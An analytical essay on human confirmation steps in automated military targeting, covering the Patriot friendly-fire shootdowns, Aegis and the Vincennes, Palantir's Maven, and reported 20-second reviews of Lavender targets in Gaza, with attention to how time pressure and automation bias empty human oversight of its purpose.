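After the Tornado shootdown, commanders had Patriot units keep their launchers on standby while the software stayed in automatic mode. No launcher could fire until someone returned it to ready, so the Army had in effect added a confirmation step. On April 2, radar interference produced a track of a ballistic missile that did not exist. The tactical director, an officer at battalion headquarters, ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." As Hawley explains, he meant only to prepare, but he either did not know or forgot that the batteries below him were in automatic mode. The first available launcher fired. Its interceptor searched for the missile, found a US Navy F/A-18 instead and killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

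The step failed because its effect depended on the system's mode, which the person using it did not have in mind. Returning a launcher to ready is a harmless preparation in semi-automatic mode, but in automatic mode it amounts to a decision to fire. Testers could have found this problem in an afternoon by asking several officers what would happen after the order, but commanders had improvised the arrangement during a war.

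Accounts differ over how far the soldiers were to blame. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reports that the military investigation found soldiers had violated standard launch procedures, though the published summary gave no details. An Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director for not stopping the engagement after the launch. Hawley considers this hindsight and argues that the crews in both shootings did what the Army had trained them to do. The investigation and Hawley could both be right, because soldiers who follow their training can still break a written procedure if the two conflict. Without the details, outsiders cannot tell which procedure the soldiers broke or whether they could have followed it in the time they had.

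### What the Army changed

After the second shooting, the Air Force, which controls when Patriot units may fire, took away their authority to fire even in self-defence. The units did not fire again in the war, but Iraq also fired no more missiles that Patriot had to stop, so this does not show that stricter human control worked. Hawley points out that a ballistic missile often arrives too soon for a unit to ask permission. If the attacks had continued, the new rule might have led to deaths on the ground.

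The automatic procedure had also worked well against the threat it was designed for. Patriot units engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened their assigned areas, and the Defense Science Board counted eight of these engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success. None of the nine missiles caused damage or deaths among coalition forces. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during the same 30 days, more than 4,000 for every enemy missile. The procedure suited a heavy missile attack but was poorly suited to airspace with so many friendly aircraft. The board recommended more operator involvement, and changes to software, displays and training to allow it.

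The Army then developed new software and a larger command post at battalion level, partly because it no longer thought that two people in a van could manage such engagements. Hawley reports that when the Army tested them in 2006, shootings of friendly aircraft and the conditions that cause them were "still all-too-frequent". The soldiers in the test had also been poorly trained, so their results were not a fair measure of the new arrangement. Army evaluators concluded that the software required more of operators than the current training standard prepared them for. The request to release the software mostly left out such problems.

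By 2017 crews were learning to question the system's classifications, and the Army had added oversight of decisions to fire. But it had not lengthened training much, and it still moved operators to other jobs before they became fully proficient. Hawley's account deserves some caution because he took part in the dispute and his own laboratory recommended several of the changes. The Defense Science Board and the British inquiry, though, made much of the same criticism.

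### When users' advice comes late or misses the point

The Army had been asking users about Patriot for years before the shootings. Under MANPRINT, its programme for human factors integration, evaluators surveyed and interviewed panels of experts about controls, displays and symbols. They missed the larger change, that successive upgrades had turned operators into supervisors of an automatic system. Hawley explains that operators unfamiliar with new functions often "don't know what they don't know". When tests did reveal problems with human performance, officials tended to treat them as training matters to fix later, and mostly never fixed them.

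A buyer who follows the recommendation to consult operators could hold dozens of interviews, improve every button and still overlook that the work itself has changed. The interviews have to cover who decides what in each operating mode, and should preferably take place after operators have worked through a failure.

Political scientist Jeffrey Ding blames the order in which armed forces develop software. In *Machine Failing* (2024), he argues that contractors often settle the design before operators can comment, and that faults found in late tests are too expensive to fix. His clearest example is also about Patriot. In 1991, a timing error that grew the longer the computer ran kept Patriot from intercepting a Scud, which killed 28 soldiers in a barracks in Saudi Arabia. Specialists had already written a correction but did not treat it as urgent, because they assumed that operators would not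 run the computer for so long without restarting it, an assumption operators could have corrected.

Early advice is also useless if nobody acts on it. Matt Jaffe, an engineer on the US Navy's Aegis air defence system in the 1970s, had used similar systems in the Vietnam War. He asked for a display showing how fast an aircraft was climbing or descending, but did not get it. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's system had correctly recorded the aircraft climbing, but the crew reported that it was descending. Jaffe's display might have prevented the mistake, although the crew may have been reading data about another aircraft that had received the same track number.

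In two of Ding's other cases, feedback from users led to changes in a system. After the destroyer USS John S. McCain collided with a tanker in 2017 and ten sailors died, the Navy asked crews about the ship's touch-screen steering. They overwhelmingly preferred mechanical controls, and in 2019 the Navy announced that it would add physical throttles. During the 2021 evacuation of Kabul, the Air Force's Kessel Run software unit used feedback from the people planning flights to repair an overloaded flight-planning tool within 12 hours. The repair helped the Air Force manage 2,627 flights. Neither change affected when a person had to approve a machine's proposal.

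Ding makes a good case that late feedback contributed to these accidents, but four accidents cannot show how much the risk falls when feedback comes earlier. He acknowledges that each accident had several overlapping causes. A fair comparison would also include the many systems that armed forces have developed in the same way without a famous accident.

### Maven and the 18th Airborne Corps

The Maven Smart System, which the American company Palantir supplies, involved users much earlier. It combines imagery and other data on a map, marks possible targets and passes them through the approval steps. In 2020, the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps began a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon, in which soldiers tried the software and told developers what to improve. Emelia Probasco of CSET examined this work in *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024).

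The corps wanted to make 1,000 decisions an hour on whether to select or dismiss a target. If 20 people shared that work and did nothing else, each decision could take 72 seconds of one person's time. The corps's claim to do with 20 people what took 2,000 in 2003 comes from people involved in the project, and CSET made it public. It did not come from a controlled trial, and it covers staff and output but not how many mistakes the 20 people would catch.

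Katrina Manson reported for Bloomberg in 2024 that one of the corps's targeting officers estimated he could approve 80 targets an hour with Maven, compared with 30 without it. That cuts the average time for each target from two minutes to 45 seconds. The software may have done enough of the preparation for 45 seconds to be sufficient. But Manson also reported that the corps's soldiers correctly recognised tanks 84% of the time, compared with about 60% for Maven, and below 30% for Maven in snow. At that level of accuracy, the human check is valuable, and shortening it is a poor way to save time.

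Users clearly influenced Maven, and developers probably learned more from watching them work than they would have from a questionnaire. But the public accounts are mostly about speed and convenience. They do not show that the corps used users' advice to choose between requiring confirmation first and allowing a veto, and then compared the results. Users who practise for a goal of 1,000 decisions an hour are also likely to ask for whatever helps them reach it.

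NATO's procurement agency bought a version of Maven for the alliance's operational command in March 2025. The agency said the purchase took six months from requirement to acquisition, making it one of the fastest in NATO's history. An American corps had already tested the product extensively, but NATO's own operators had little time to influence the design before the purchase. They may also work under different national rules on who can approve a target.

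Reports of American use in 2026 add claims about speed but little about how people checked the software's proposals. In March, during the fighting with Iran, Admiral Brad Cooper, the commander of US forces in the Middle East, said that people always make the final decision. His statement, quoted at the beginning, doesn't show how often those people rejected what the software proposed.

### Allegations about targeting in Gaza

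The most serious allegations about a confirmation step concern Israel's war in Gaza. In April 2024, Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine and Local Call that a system called Lavender marked people as suspected militants, citing six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They said it marked as many as 37,000 people early in the war, and that officers often spent about 20 seconds on each person before authorising an attack, mainly to check that the target was a man.

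The officers described a deliberate decision by their commanders. They said the army approved the system for wide use about two weeks into the war and stopped requiring anyone to examine the underlying intelligence each time, after staff had checked a sample and found the system about 90% accurate. They also spoke of constant pressure to produce more targets. One told the Guardian that he had "zero added value as a human" beyond giving a stamp of approval. The Guardian obtained the officers' accounts from Abraham, so its report does not independently confirm his.

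The Israeli military rejected this description. It said that it does not use an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone is one, and that the system in question is a database for cross-referencing intelligence. It also said that its directives require analysts to examine each target independently and verify that an attack would comply with international law.

The two accounts contradict each other about what the system does. They conflict less about the review, because an army can require an independent examination and its officers can still spend 20 seconds on it. To establish how officers carried out the review, an investigator would need records of how long they spent, what they opened and how often they said no. Neither side has published such records, so the 20-second figure remains an allegation, though a specific one, by unnamed officers who said they had done the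 work.

### How a confirmation step loses its purpose

The cases involve different tasks, and the figures for time come from sources of very different quality.

| Case | Time for a decision | Basis of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Patriot and the Tornado | About a minute, or less than 10 seconds | British inquiry, or Hawley |
| Maven, the corps's goal | 72 seconds of one person's time | Arithmetic, assuming 20 people |
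| Maven, one officer | 45 seconds | His own estimate of 80 targets an hour |
| Lavender | About 20 seconds | Unnamed officers; the military describes a fuller review |

Forty-five seconds can be enough for an officer to approve a target if colleagues have already examined it carefully and he has only one point left to check. But each person in the chain may assume that someone else did the careful examination. As more proposals arrive, the colleagues also have less time for each one, and the final approval looks the same whether or not they did their work.

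Commanders partly control how much time people have to review each target. The speed of incoming missiles limited the Patriot crews' time, and no commander could have given them more. Forces looking for targets on land can often wait, so a commander who asks for more targets each day is choosing to give reviewers less time for each one. Even if the buyer specified that a person must confirm each target first, and the supplier delivered such a system, an order for twice as many targets halves the time for each confirmation unless the commander also adds people.

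Commanders also decide what a reviewer must establish before confirming a target. According to the officers, a Lavender reviewer who checked only that the target was a man had done what the army required, although this hardly helps to distinguish a militant from a civilian. A stricter rule would name the evidence that a reviewer must examine and treat an unfinished check as a refusal. Reviewers must then be free to refuse often, because an officer who expects trouble for rejecting targets, but none for approving doubtful ones, will soon start approving doubtful ones.

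Long periods without failures also encourage automation bias. Major General Michael Vane, who asked for the human factors study of Patriot, described an operator's day as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic" in an email that Hawley quotes. CSET warns that organisations may rely too heavily on decision support in extreme situations, when they are willing to take greater risks. Human intervention that worked in a calm exercise may therefore be weakest when commanders most want results.

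### What case reports can establish

Case reports are useful for showing how failures happen. A single shooting was enough to prove that an order to prepare launchers could cause a launch, and an army can fix that fault without knowing how common it is. The reports also describe pressures that a laboratory test would probably leave out, such as missing radio equipment or a commander's demand for more targets.

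They are much worse at showing how often something happens. Two of the 11 engagements by American Patriot units in 2003 were against friendly aircraft, a rate of 18%. Measured against 41,000 coalition sorties, the same two shootings are about one in 20,000. Ding gives a rate of 25% because he includes an incident in which an American F-16 attacked a Patriot battery after its radar had locked on to the aircraft. These rates measure different things, and none shows how often operators stopped a wrong engagement, because a prevented accident rarely leads to a public inquiry.

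A case report cannot show what would have happened with a different level of human intervention. Requiring the director to confirm before firing might have saved the F/A-18, if he had understood what he was confirming. It might also have let a ballistic missile through on another day. In Gaza, a longer review would have helped only if the reviewers had had better evidence and permission to act on it.

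Secrecy makes it harder to learn what happened. The Defense Science Board's full report on Patriot is classified. *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (Ricks, 2004) reported that Central Command did not release the F/A-18 findings for more than 20 months because its commander had asked for a review. A spokeswoman could not give the review's outcome. The British inquiry into the Tornado took 12 months, partly because it struggled to get American technical data in a usable format, according to the *Twenty-First Report* of the British Parliament's Public Accounts Committee.

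The public record is also selective. Ding notes that the official report on the Vincennes mentions the ship's captain more than 70 times but never mentions the company that developed its air defence system. He argues that military boards of inquiry tend to avoid examining design decisions because doing so could implicate senior procurement officials. The people who release figures on Maven have reasons to emphasise savings. The officers who spoke about Lavender wanted to expose a practice, and the Israeli military wanted to defend its conduct.

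None of these public cases shows that operators' advice during a purchase changed the level of human intervention and then improved the results. Patriot's level of intervention changed several times, but mainly because of war experience and orders. Maven's users shaped the software, but no published evidence shows that they changed the level or caught more errors. Kessel Run's users helped fix a tool that had no such level to change, and the McCain's crews gave their views only after ten sailors had died.
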